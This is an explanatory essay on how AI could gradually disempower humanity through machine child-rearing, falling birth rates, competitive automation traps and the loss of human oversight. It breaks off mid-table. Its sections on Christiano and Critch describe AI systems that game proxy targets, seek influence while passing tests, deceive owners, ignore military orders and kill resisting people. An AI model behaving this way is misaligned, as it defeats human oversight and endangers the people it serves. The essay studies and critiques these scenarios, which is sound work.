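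Machines can evidently teach well. But the Harvard students were adults who had chosen a demanding course, and in the other two trials a person kept the children working or checked what the machine told them. None of these trials lasted long enough to show how years of machine teaching would affect children.

Discipline is harder to automate. A parent has to refuse things and put up with the child's anger, whereas a company that earns money from the time children spend with an AI companion has a reason to keep them pleased. But the buyer is usually a parent, who could demand a stricter product. Another problem is deciding when a robot should physically enforce rules. Most people would want it to stop a child from running into traffic, but the Sharkeys ask whether it should also take away a doughnut to prevent obesity.

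### Could a generation raised by machines take the job back?

In the dependence scenario, a whole generation taught and comforted by machines would take its values from them and grow up without the wish or the skill to raise children. For this to happen, nearly every family would have to hand over most of the care from early in a child's life. The machines would have to influence children more than parents and friends did, and in ways that made raising a child seem unimportant or unpleasant. The children would also have to be unable, as adults, to learn what they had missed.

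Some evidence suggests that children defer to machines. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues asked 7- to 9-year-olds which of several lines matched another in length. Alone, the children got 87 per cent right. When three small robots first gave the same wrong answer aloud, the children got 75 per cent right, and about three-quarters of their mistakes matched the robots'. Adults in the same position ignored the robots. Copying answers about lines for a few minutes is very different from adopting a moral outlook, but the result suggests that children are more open to influence than adults.

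Children also learn a lot from each other. The psychologist Judith Rich Harris pointed out that immigrants' children usually end up with the accent of their playmates, not of their parents. If friends matter that much, a machine at home would matter less than the scenario assumes, unless all the friends had the same machine. Families now pass on millions of slightly different mixtures of beliefs. A few companies could replace this variety with much the same answers for everyone, and would then have an influence over children that no church or school system has had. Parents might instead order a tutor that matches their own religion or politics, and their children could grow up without ever hearing a disagreement.

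Neither outcome by itself leads to permanent dependence. A machine could teach children that looking after a baby is among the best things a person can do, and show them how. Permanent dependence would require machines that teach the opposite, or that make human company seem like too much trouble without anyone intending it. Bryson worried about the second possibility, that some children would come to prefer machines for life because they are more predictable than people. Adults with that preference would find a baby's unexplained crying at night especially hard.

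A society that had handed child-rearing to machines would recover the skill more easily than the wish to do it. Petters and colleagues observe that few adults know how to raise a child when they start. They learn by trial and error, from the child's reactions, and from more experienced people. Of these, only the experienced people would be missing, and only if almost every family had stopped raising its own children. If one family in ten carried on, a country with ten million families would still have a million to learn from. Harlow's group found that monkeys raised without mothers often neglected or attacked their first infant, but many of them treated later ones adequately. This suggests that even severe early deprivation need not destroy the ability to care for young.

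The history of the kibbutzim is the closest thing to a test of whether parents would want to hand over child-rearing. According to Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994), the founders raised children together partly for practical reasons, since the children got the only brick building while adults lived in tents. The founders also hoped to discourage individualism, end inequality between the sexes and produce people better suited to communal life. Many of the parents who later moved their children home to sleep had themselves slept in children's houses. The communal kibbutzim in the study by Sagi and colleagues all voted for home sleeping within two years of the researchers' visits, and many had waited mainly because they couldn't afford bigger homes. In *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children* (2002), Aviezer and colleagues argue that communal sleeping was "predestined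 to end".

People whose upbringing was designed to weaken family ties still wanted to put their own children to bed. These parents had advantages that children raised by machines might lack. As children, they had spent time with their mothers and fathers every day, and their other carers were human. They could also see ordinary families elsewhere in Israel, and they belonged to an assembly that could vote to change the rules.

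They could also believe that their children would be better off at home, and the attachment studies supported that belief. Parents in an automated society might face the opposite evidence. If children with machine carers slept better, learned faster and had fewer accidents, a mother who wanted to raise her child herself might seem selfish, as a parent who refused to use a car seat would today. She could hand the child over despite having both the wish and the skill to raise it.

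## Would people go on having children?

About two-thirds of the world's people already live in countries with too few births to keep the population constant. AI could lower births further if people spend time with it instead of with partners and children, or raise them by taking over much of the work of parenthood. It is unclear from the evidence which effect would be larger. Low birth rates alone would take many centuries to cause extinction, but they could shrink the population greatly within three or four generations.

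### Extinction without a disaster

Falling births could end humanity even while machines kept everyone fed, healthy and entertained. Critch and Tsimerman leave this possibility out of their classification of AI catastrophes because they see killing as more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. They apologise in case the omission is "a conceptual or moral failing".

Replacement fertility is the number of births per woman that keeps a population constant without migration. Where child mortality is low, it is about 2.1. It is slightly above two because mothers have a few more boys than girls and some children die before they can become parents. If women have f births each, a population of N people becomes, after g generations,

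N × (f/2.1)^g

At 1.4 births per woman, each generation is two-thirds the size of the last. Nearly a fifth of countries, including China, Italy and Spain, were below that rate in 2024, according to Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024). In the table, the starting population is 8 billion and a generation is 30 years.

| Births per woman | Size of each generation compared with the last | After 3 generations (90 years) | After 10 generations (300 years) |
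|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86 per cent | 5.0 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 1.4 | 67 per cent | 2.4 billion | 140 million |
| 1.0 | 48 per cent | 860 million | 4.8 million |
| 0.8 | 38 per cent | 440 million | 520,000 |

A real population shrinks more slowly at first, because older people live on alongside the smaller generations. Even if the whole world had as few births per woman as South Korea, hundreds of millions of people would be left in about 100 years. This makes it hard to defend Turchin and Denkenberger's suggestion that people could become an "endangered species" by then. At 1.4 births per woman, the population would take nearly 1,200 years to fall to a thousand.

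In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) made a fuller projection that follows each age group. If world fertility settled at 1.66, the American rate in 2020, births would fall from about 140 million a year in 2022 to below 10 million by 2445. They don't expect the decline to continue until nobody is left. They worry that some other disaster could more easily wipe out a small population, and that such a population would have too few scientists and specialised workers to sustain a modern economy. AI labour would largely remove the second worry, but the first would remain, especially if people had also forgotten how to manage without the machines.

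### Why births are falling

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think it has probably fallen below replacement for the first time in history. They put global replacement fertility at about 2.2, because more children die young in poor countries. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). In recent data, 37 countries had 9.3 per cent fewer births than the UN had projected.

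Fertility has fallen most steeply in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, so the usual explanation, rich women's careers, can't fully account for this. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that no standard explanation fits, and they conjecture that modern society itself is responsible. In their account, its large organisations and formal qualifications make it hard to have a third child and easy to have none, and women's position outside the home has changed faster than men's role inside it. Small changes in behaviour are enough to cause a large fall, since fertility drops from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman if half of all women have one child fewer.

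In *Downside of Fertility*, the economist Claudia Goldin puts more weight on bargaining within couples. Women with careers marry later, and they need a credible assurance that a husband will do his share at home. Sharing that work now costs couples more income because "greedy" jobs pay more per hour to people who also work evenings and weekends.

No country has yet reversed a deep fall in fertility. In records going back to women born in 1950, Geruso and Spears found 27 countries where the average number of children over a woman's lifetime had dropped below 1.9, and it has not since risen above 2 in any of them. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect very low fertility to last, but they say AI and changes in the make-up of the population could alter the outlook.

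### How AI could lower births

Better entertainment could make single life more attractive. *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* (Yanagimoto, 2026) examines this in Japan, where only about 2 per cent of births are outside marriage. In a 2021 survey of single people aged 25 to 34, 27 per cent of men and 31 per cent of women gave the freedom of single life as a reason for not marrying, though the most common reason was not having met the right person.

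Yanagimoto built a model in which people compare single life with marriage, and couples bargain over who gets free time. In the model, changes in leisure, women's wages and gender roles together accounted for 21 per cent of the fall in marriage since the late 2000s and 73 per cent of the fall in births. Leisure contributed most to the fall in births. But the model represents better leisure technology simply as an increase in how much people value free time, so it can show that such a change could produce much of the decline, but not that games or phones caused it.

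Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think smartphones have sped up the decline more than they have caused it. Earlier technologies had mixed effects. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found that women in Brazil had fewer children once their area could receive a television network whose soap operas mostly showed small families. In Germany, Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella found that fast internet raised births among highly educated women, perhaps because it let them work from home. An AI system that talks to people every day might influence them more than a soap opera, towards having more children or fewer, depending on what its makers or users prefer.

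AI companions could compete with partners more directly than games do, but trials so far have been too short to show whether using these companions keeps people single.

If machines look after people in old age, people may also have less practical need for children. Pauline Rossi and Mathilde Godard found that births fell in Namibia when the government extended pensions to people who had none. Most rich countries have had pensions for generations, though, so this effect may largely have happened there already.

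Job losses could also affect whether people have children, if people don't want to marry someone without steady work. Anelli, Giuntella and Stella compared American regions that had more industrial robots with regions that had fewer. In the regions with more robots, married couples had fewer children, but births outside marriage rose and the overall birth rate did not change.

### How AI could raise births

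The strongest reason to expect more births is that children take a lot of time, and full automation would give parents more of it. In Yanagimoto's Japanese data, a first child added 59 hours a week to the mother's housework and childcare. She gave up 25 hours of paid work and 34 hours of leisure, while the father gave up 7 hours of leisure. After full automation, mothers would have no paid work to lose, greedy jobs would no longer exist, and machines could take over many of the chores.

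In 2005 Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Guillaume Vandenbroucke argued that washing machines, refrigerators and other appliances helped cause the baby boom of the mid-twentieth century by cutting the work of raising a family. Martha Bailey and William Collins tested the idea and found little support for it. Between 1940 and 1960, births did not rise more in the American counties where electricity and appliances spread fastest. The Amish, a religious community that used few modern appliances, had a baby boom as well.

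AI might raise birth rates where household appliances did not, because it could look after children as well as do chores. Singapore gives some idea of what happens when families can buy that kind of help. About one in five households there employs a live-in domestic worker, and Aris reports that the government has set aside almost S$7 billion to support marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year. The fertility rate still fell to a record low of 0.87 children per woman in 2025. But Singaporean parents also work long hours and compete hard over their children's schooling. Full automation would end the long hours, but parents might go on competing even if qualifications no longer led to jobs.

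Secure income seems to raise births a little. Sarah Cowan and Kiara Douds found that larger payments from Alaska's oil dividend led to more births one and two years later, especially among disadvantaged groups. Some of these parents may only have had a child sooner. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, warn that policies to encourage births can have large effects on a year's birth figures while barely changing how many children women have over their lives.

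A study of Swedish lottery players, *Fortunate Families?*, found that men who won large prizes were more likely to marry and had more children, but winning had no clear effect on how many children women had. The researchers suggest that wealth made the men more attractive as partners. If so, a basic income might not have the same effect, because it would not make any man richer relative to other men.

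*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models how AI affects births through income. If AI makes workers more productive, wages rise and families have slightly more children. If AI replaces workers easily enough, wages and births both fall. Yango considers the second case unrealistic on present evidence, but that case resembles full automation. The model has no basic income to replace lost wages, so it can't show what would happen if families had both money and free time.

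In European surveys, people typically say that two children is ideal, which is more than they have on average. If AI removed every practical obstacle and people had the families they say they want, birth rates in the lowest-fertility countries would rise a good deal, but only to around replacement level, perhaps just below it.

Governments might also lose interest in the problem. The economist Adair Turner, in an article on interest.co.nz, expects machines to be able to do most human jobs, and suggests that less than 1 per cent of the world's people could produce all its food by 2100. Nater (2026), in *Experts*, cites him among those who think low fertility may be good for the economy. Turner's argument is a fair answer to fears of a labour shortage, but it also means that a government with enough machines would have little economic reason to care how few citizens it had.

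### Would large families take over?

Some people want large families whatever everyone else does, and their children make up more than their share of the next generation. If those children also want large families, births should eventually recover. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added this process to the UN's forecasting method. In their model, fertility changes in each generation by roughly

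Δf = h² × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of births per woman and θ is the average number of children in the families that children come from. θ is larger than f because no child comes from a childless family and many come from large ones. Heritability, h², is the fraction of the variation in family size that comes from genetic differences. Collins and Page set it at 0.3, the middle of the range that studies of twins and families usually find.

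They assume a spread of family sizes that makes θ one child higher than f, so fertility rises by 0.3 births per woman in each generation. A country at 1.4 would return to replacement level in two or three generations. Their central forecast for world fertility at the end of the century is 2.21, compared with 1.82 under the UN's method.

Experience so far is less encouraging, as Japan's fertility has been below replacement for about 50 years without recovering. Selection may still have been raising births there, but more slowly than social changes were lowering them. Family size also passes only weakly from parents to children. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports that people have about 4 per cent more children for each additional sibling they grew up with.

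Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, work out when selection fails. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have F daughters each, and a fraction p of those daughters go on to have large families themselves. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

p × F < 1

A group whose women average 1.2 daughters, or roughly two and a half children, has to keep more than 83 per cent of its children as members to grow through births alone. In one example, the group keeps 80 per cent and also attracts a quarter of the children of low-fertility parents, who average only a third of a daughter per woman. The whole population still shrinks by about 1 per cent a generation. If the group kept 85 per cent, the population would grow.

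Fertility in the group can also fall. Arenberg and colleagues found declines in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries. In the United States, religious women born in the 1970s had about 20 per cent fewer children than those born in the 1940s, and the fall was about the same among other women.

The Amish are the best example on the other side. Amish women have around six children, or three daughters, and roughly 85 per cent of children stay, so p × F is about 2.5. North America's Amish population is now around 400,000 and has doubled about every 20 years. At that pace it would reach 140 million in about 170 years. Geruso and Spears doubt that a small, close community could keep its customs once it had hundreds of millions of members. They also cite simulations in which a high-fertility group needs about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. But preventing extinction is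 much easier than preventing decline, because it takes only one group that keeps replacing itself and has enough land and food.

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model in which low fertility lasts only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing. AI could keep providing them, through entertainment and companions that appeal even to people who had resisted the earlier ways of life. AI could also help a religious community keep its young members, if parents gave their children a machine tutor that taught only what the community believed.

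## Does this outcome need anyone to intend it?

People could lose control of their economies and governments to machines without anyone intending it. Firms, voters and parents would only have to keep making choices that seemed sensible at the time. Extinction is harder to explain this way, because starving people fight back. Some people might also be partly to blame for the loss of control, since they could see it coming and profit from it.

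### When targets replace purposes

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano began by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are not. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the one that works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would make the country better, because nobody can quickly check whether he is right. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it makes persuading Bob much easier but does less to help him understand.

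Institutions give AI targets that stand in for what people want. A police force might aim for fewer reported crimes, and a company for higher profits. For a while this does make people richer and safer. Then the AI finds ways to hit the target without serving its purpose. The police can reduce complaints by hiding their failures or making it harder to complain. Investors who want to improve the world end up with advisers who only persuade them that they have.

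People notice some of these failures and correct the targets. But as the systems grow more complicated, people need AI to make the corrections too, and they have to give that AI a measurable target as well. Eventually human reasoning has little effect on where society is heading, an outcome Christiano calls "going out with a whimper". Most people may never agree at any one time that something has gone wrong. Christiano expects angry demands for reform, but he thinks that most would be badly aimed and that a state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

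Something like the early stage may already happen when a company trains its AI to earn high ratings, since Claude's users tended to give higher ratings to conversations that risked undermining their judgement. The later stage is more speculative. People have often replaced bad targets with better ones, and AI might make that easier, for example by finding crimes that the police had left out of their figures.

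Christiano also described a more violent ending, in which some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well in order to get it, so a test could not easily distinguish it from one that simply did its job. Such systems might be useful and harmless for years. During a war or a natural disaster, so many could stop working as intended that people would be unable to recover. People could also lose control quietly, with generals giving an order and finding that the machines ignored it. No person intends this ending, but the machines' own aims help to cause it. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, though he thought it very plausible that it would by default.

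### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, looks for the cause in competition rather than in any particular machine. He compares this competition to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it survives disturbances and doesn't depend on who plays which part.

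His main example, the "Production Web", starts with software that helps managers run their companies. It soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities trade more and more with one another and replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Customers get plenty of cheap goods, so courts find no harm to punish, and regulators can't follow the transactions. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they rely on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

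Critch's versions of the story all end the same way. In one retelling, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules.

The stories explain why closing one reckless company might achieve little, since a competitor could take its place. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to the idea, said that the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions and effective regulation, explains such failures better than the behaviour of particular firms. But Critch gave all the stories the same ending, so they are not evidence that this ending is likely. He also draws a more hopeful point from the restaurant example, which is that persuading the whole group to go somewhere else can be easier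 than persuading one person to leave the group.

### An extinction that nobody plans

Critch and Tsimerman sort AI catastrophes by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether that was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. Their unintentional scenario moves quickly:

- **2026.** Language models become the standard way to handle business correspondence in many industries. Customers who reach a human ask to speak to a machine.
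- **2027.** Humanoid robots become common assistants at home and at work, and many people come to think of theirs as friends.
- **2028–29.** People argue about whether robots are conscious, and some countries give them legal rights. Politicians promise to do whatever their AI advisers recommend, and in some countries AI systems later hold office themselves.
- **2030.** Robots join the workforce as legal persons. They become the main producers and consumers, and people become a minority of voters.
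- **After 2030.** Solar panels earn more than crops, so farmland disappears. People protest, but they have no economic or political power. Machines kill those who turn to violence, and most of the others starve.

Nobody in this story sets out to exterminate humanity, but people do make several deliberate decisions that lead there. For example, legislatures would have to give robots rights and votes, and they could refuse. Robots without rights or votes could still take people's jobs, but they couldn't outvote anyone, and their earnings would belong to their owners.

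### A game that every firm loses

People can also bring about a result that none of them wants even when they foresee it. Suppose 100 firms sell to the same customers, many of whom work for those firms. A firm that replaces its workers with machines saves 5. Its former workers then spend 10 less, which costs each of the 100 firms 0.1, so the firm that replaced them still gains 4.9. But if every firm does the same, each saves 5 and loses 10, leaving it 5 worse off than before.

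| Other firms that replace their workers | Change in profit if this firm keeps its workers | Change in profit if it replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +4.9 |
| 49 | −4.9 | 0 |
| All 99 | −9.9 | −5 |

A firm earns 4.9 more by replacing its workers than by keeping them, whatever the other firms do. This is a collective trap, because when every firm makes its best choice, all of them end up worse off than if they had all kept their workers. They could promise one another to do so, but each would gain 4.9 by breaking its promise.

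Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, work out when this happens. Let s be what a firm saves on each job it automates, ℓ the customer spending that disappears with the job, and N the number of firms. If every job is equally easy to automate, the trap exists when

ℓ/N < s < ℓ

A firm automates when the saving is larger than its own share of the lost spending, ℓ/N. The firms lose as a group when the saving is smaller than the whole loss, ℓ. With a saving of 5 and a loss of 10, three firms are enough for each to automate even though all of them end up worse off. A monopolist would not automate in this case, because the whole loss would fall on its own sales.

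If some jobs are harder to automate than others, firms may stop before they have replaced everyone, but they still automate too many jobs. In one illustration, a machine costs 30 per cent of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that very many competing firms would then automate twice as many jobs as would be best for their combined profits. The problem is worse if AI produces more than a worker, because each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by producing more, and these gains cancel out when they all do it.

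Owners lose from the trap only while machines remain fairly expensive. Suppose a worker earns 12 and spends 10 of it with these firms, and a machine that does the same job costs 7. Replacing the worker saves the employer 5 but costs the firms as a group 10 in sales. If the machine's cost falls to 1, the saving rises to 11, and the firms gain 1 per worker replaced even if every firm does it. Owners would then have no shared interest in holding back, and only the workers would lose.

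The model also leaves out what the machines' makers might spend at the same firms, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do consider spending by the firms' owners. In the game, owners who spent their whole saving of 5 in the industry would replace only half of the missing 10. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the effect may be too small to detect if laid-off workers find new jobs fast enough. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be a sign of the effect.

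The logic of the game extends beyond lost sales to any harm that many people share and each person adds to only slightly. If citizens have influence partly because employers and governments need their work, each employer that automates reduces that influence a little and has almost no reason to take the loss into account.

There is evidence from social media that people can knowingly be in a collective trap. In experiments with American college students, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that the average user of TikTok or Instagram wanted payment to leave the platform while other students stayed. But on average, the same users would have paid to have everyone leave, including themselves. Parents could face similar pressure over AI tutors. A mother who would prefer that no child had one might still buy one so that her son isn't the only pupil in his class without one.

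### Ignorance, foresight, indifference and malice

Although nobody has to intend the outcome, some people might. Those who contribute to it could be in any of four states of mind.

| State of mind | What the person expects and wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Doesn't see the harm coming | A manager who approves software orders without noticing that nobody can check them any more |
| Foresight | Expects the harm and would rather avoid it, but can't prevent it alone | The head of a firm in the game |
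| Indifference | Expects the harm and doesn't care | A seller who knows that a product makes lonely people lonelier |
| Malice | Wants the harm | Someone who thinks humanity deserves to die out |

Warnings help most when people don't know the danger, but the firms in the game already know everything a warning could tell them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that within a year "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion". He evidently expected a race, whether or not he expected it to do harm.

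People may also cause harm unknowingly at first, then carry on after they learn of it because they don't care. Cigarette makers learned that smoking caused cancer and then spent decades casting doubt on it. A company that discovers its AI companion keeps people talking by making them feel guilty could do the same. An owner of machines might resist a tax on them, and a ruler might be glad of citizens too absorbed in games to protest. Each could help bring about a permanent loss of human control without wanting it, simply by benefiting from the next step towards it and having enough money or power to defend that step.

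Critch now puts much more weight on people who accept the final outcome. In 2024 he estimated a 35 per cent chance that humanity would die out after losing control of one of the first AGI systems, and a further 50 per cent chance that people would gradually hand over the economy and die out as a result. He thought the handover would most probably happen in the 2030s and the last deaths in the 2040s. In this second scenario, industries that build and supply machines, such as mining, construction and freight, would grow, while those that serve only people, such as farming, health care and education, would shrink.

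Critch expects this because he thinks 1 to 10 per cent of people would tolerate it and gain power by doing so, until machines replaced them too. He calls their attitude "successionism", which means accepting machines as a species that will replace humanity. He says some successionists want to punish humanity for the damage it has done, while others see AI systems as humanity's children.

Critch bases his estimate mostly on his own conversations with hundreds of people in the field. He guesses that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps 10 per cent, feel all right about causing human extinction. This is worrying if true, but his conversations were not a survey, and people don't always act on what they say. Critch also includes selfish and short-sighted people in this group, though they may never have thought about extinction. They belong under indifference or ignorance, and the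 group would be smaller without them.

He gives no calculation for the 50 per cent. In 2021 he put the chance of extinction this century from a similar race between cultures at 10 per cent or more. It is also unclear how so small a group would prevail, since most people with money and power would strongly oppose their own extinction. It could if its members ran the leading companies and everyone else was ignorant or trapped, but the outcome would then depend at least as much on the majority as on the successionists.

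### Would people put up with it?

In accounts where nobody intends the outcome, usually nobody stops it either. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this unrealistic. He objects that every feedback loop makes things worse in both the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and another by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects many smaller harms from AI to accumulate until society collapses. In real societies, he argues, people who lose out organise, and their resistance can slow or redirect a technology.

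English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Jedlička expects countries to take different paths, because the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and the Chinese government tightly controls companies. He thinks upheaval could come before the technology does, if enough people believe it is close. He calls this a "social singularity".

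This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth, worldwide decline, but a weaker reason to think that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers failed to stop factories from mechanising. The screenwriters won partly because the studios needed them, which would no longer be true after full automation. Resistance would probably have to come while most people still had jobs and could strike. Jedlička's idea that people may react before the technology arrives makes such early resistance more plausible.

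Conflict could also speed up automation. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", people whose living depends on AI, organising against its opponents. Two hostile countries might each automate their armies faster for fear of falling behind. He admits that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest. If he is right, the future is harder to predict, but not necessarily safer.

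### Would trustworthy AI advisers warn people in time?

When Critch published the Production Web, Christiano replied that it seemed to require AI systems that did not do what their owners wanted. Shareholders don't want to starve, so an automated chief executive that really served them would tell the board what was happening and use the company's resources to keep the shareholders alive.

Christiano also doubted that looking after people would put such a company at much of a competitive disadvantage. Suppose one owner saves 95 per cent of their income and everyone else saves 99 per cent. By his rough estimate, that owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third.

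Carl Shulman, another researcher, applied the argument to governments. The United States, its allies and China account for about 40 per cent of the world economy on his figures, and they have avoided a nuclear war with one another. If their AI advisers were honest, their leaders would learn that an uncontrolled race was going to kill them too, and only a handful of governments would have to agree to stop it. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but he thought they probably wouldn't.

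Critch answered that an AI system can serve its owners well without serving them perfectly. At first, a company's board might meet regularly with its automated chief executive to check the system's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without them, even though the system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none wants its company to be the only slow one. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners happy while its decisions move away from what they want is a standard example of an AI that fails to serve them.

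They disagree partly about what to call this failure, but the firm game helps show how much good advice would achieve. Honest advisers can correct ignorance, but the firms in the game are not ignorant. An honest adviser would tell each firm that replacing its workers was the most profitable choice. Advice would help most when few parties had to agree and all of them stood to lose badly, as with a few governments facing extinction. It would help least with relative disempowerment, because the owners and leaders who received the advice might benefit from the change, and an adviser loyal to a company's owners has no reason to warn its former staff.

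Honest AI advisers can also be mistaken. One participant in the same discussion imagined military AI systems that sincerely recommend threats of automatic retaliation and so cause a war neither side wanted. Shulman thought an AI powerful enough for leaders to trust with such decisions would foresee the danger. But nobody can yet guarantee that AI advisers will be honest, and in Christiano's 2019 scenario they are among the systems that deceive people.

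### Could people die out without a takeover?

People with governments and armies are unlikely to let farms disappear. Farming accounts for roughly 4 per cent of the world's output today. In an economy ten times as large, the same amount of food would take 0.4 per cent if its cost did not change. Even if competition for land made food ten times as expensive, it would take the same share of output as it does now, so the world could still afford it. Any government that still answered to its people would have good reason to protect some farmland.

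The Production Web suggests in reply that people only have to stay passive until closing the automated companies would also cut off their own supplies. In one version, governments can't shut the companies down without fighting a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. This explains why people might be unable to go back to an economy without the machines, but not why they couldn't keep the machines and set aside land for crops.

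In these stories, force finally stops the people who resist. The companies' facilities are "well-defended", and Critch and Tsimerman's robots kill people who rebel. By that stage the machines have effectively taken over, even if nobody planned it. One critic of Critch's forecast argued that technology capable of running an economy without people would probably also let somebody kill everyone much faster, by accident or on purpose. If so, humanity is unlikely to end by slow starvation.

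Falling births could end humanity without any force, even if people kept full control of their governments throughout.

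## What could stop or reverse the process?

People could still stop or reverse most of the process today, because they own the machines, elect many of the governments and know how to do nearly all the work. It is less clear how they would keep those advantages. Lawmakers have written detailed rules about chatbots for children, but nobody has tried a remedy for lost wages and lost influence at close to the necessary scale. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

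### Protecting income and bargaining power

A government could give citizens a share of the machines before their wages fell. For example, it could make every company give a public fund enough new shares each year to dilute its other owners by 1 per cent. The fund would pay every citizen the same dividend. In the earlier example, automation cost workers 30 and raised owners' income to 270, so the fund would need about 11 per cent of all capital to make up the loss. It would reach that share in about 12 years.

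Sweden tried something similar. In the 1970s the trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue shares to union-run funds in proportion to their profits. Parliament created a much weaker version in 1983, and a new government abolished it after the 1991 election. A fund like this needs political support for a decade or more before it owns enough to matter, and the owners whose stakes it dilutes will oppose it throughout.

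A guaranteed income could start sooner, and in trials people who received cash worked only a little less. But a later government can cut it. Alaska's constitution protects the capital in the state's oil fund but not the yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which left each resident with $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. A constitution could fix the payment as a share of national output. That would make cuts harder and keep people's share from shrinking as the economy grew, though people would still depend on the state.

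A job guarantee provides an occupation as well as pay. It helped people in Marienthal, but no machine was doing the work they were given. A law can also reserve a role for humans. New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949, and Oregon had a similar rule from 1951 until 2023. A state can evidently preserve a job for decades after customers could do it themselves. But the attendants have little bargaining power, because in a long strike drivers would see that they could fill their own tanks. A reserved role protects human influence better if it carries authority, as a judge's does.

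### Human decision rights

Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI may do alone in some fields, and restrict its ownership of assets. The European Union already gives people a right to avoid some purely automated decisions, the basis for the 2023 ruling on credit scores. Its AI Act also requires that people be able to override high-risk systems.

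Proper human oversight of AI is expensive. If a company's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, the company would need more than 100 full-time staff to spend five minutes on each. It would save a lot of money by letting a few people approve everything unread. Kulveit and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because the more an oversight rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it. Countries without such a rule could also overtake those with one. The researchers therefore think limits on AI will mostly delay the process.

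Regulators could at least test whether human reviewers read the decisions they approve. Airports project fake images of weapons onto security staff's X-ray displays and record who notices them. A regulator could similarly add deliberate errors to the decisions sent to a bank's reviewers. If the reviewers missed most of the errors, the bank could not claim that a human had made the decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen people's influence through faster democratic procedures and AI "delegates" that represent a person's interests at machine speed. A delegate might help a tenant negotiate with a landlord's software. But the tenant would be handing over one more decision, and could lose the ability to tell whether the delegate had done well.

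### Critch's plan for human industries

In 2024 Critch proposed strengthening industries that serve people rather than machines, which he expects to shrink. Companies in these industries would lose their customers if people died or became destitute, so they have a commercial reason to lobby for human survival. Critch wants them to gain enough from AI in the next few years to compete with industries that can sell to machines. He describes the aim as a kind of regulatory capture, with humanity as the special interest group. He chose health care and co-founded a company that uses AI to collect patients' records, research their questions and prepare them for appointments.

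Industries defend their customers' ability to pay. American hospitals, for instance, lobby against cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, because it pays many of their patients' bills. The example also shows a weakness of the plan, since the government provides the money and could decide to stop.

One critic asked how people could keep this kind of influence over regulators if they had no economic, political or military power. Critch agreed that they couldn't, and that people must keep some power over machines to survive. His plan therefore depends on people using their power while they still have it. He gives humanity about a 15 per cent chance of surviving to 2050, so he doesn't expect the plan to succeed easily.

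Even a powerful health industry might not protect people's freedom. Like vets treating pets, it could have a commercial interest in keeping people alive but none in letting them make decisions.

### Rules on companions and toys

Governments have moved fastest to protect children. The table shows the main rules in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
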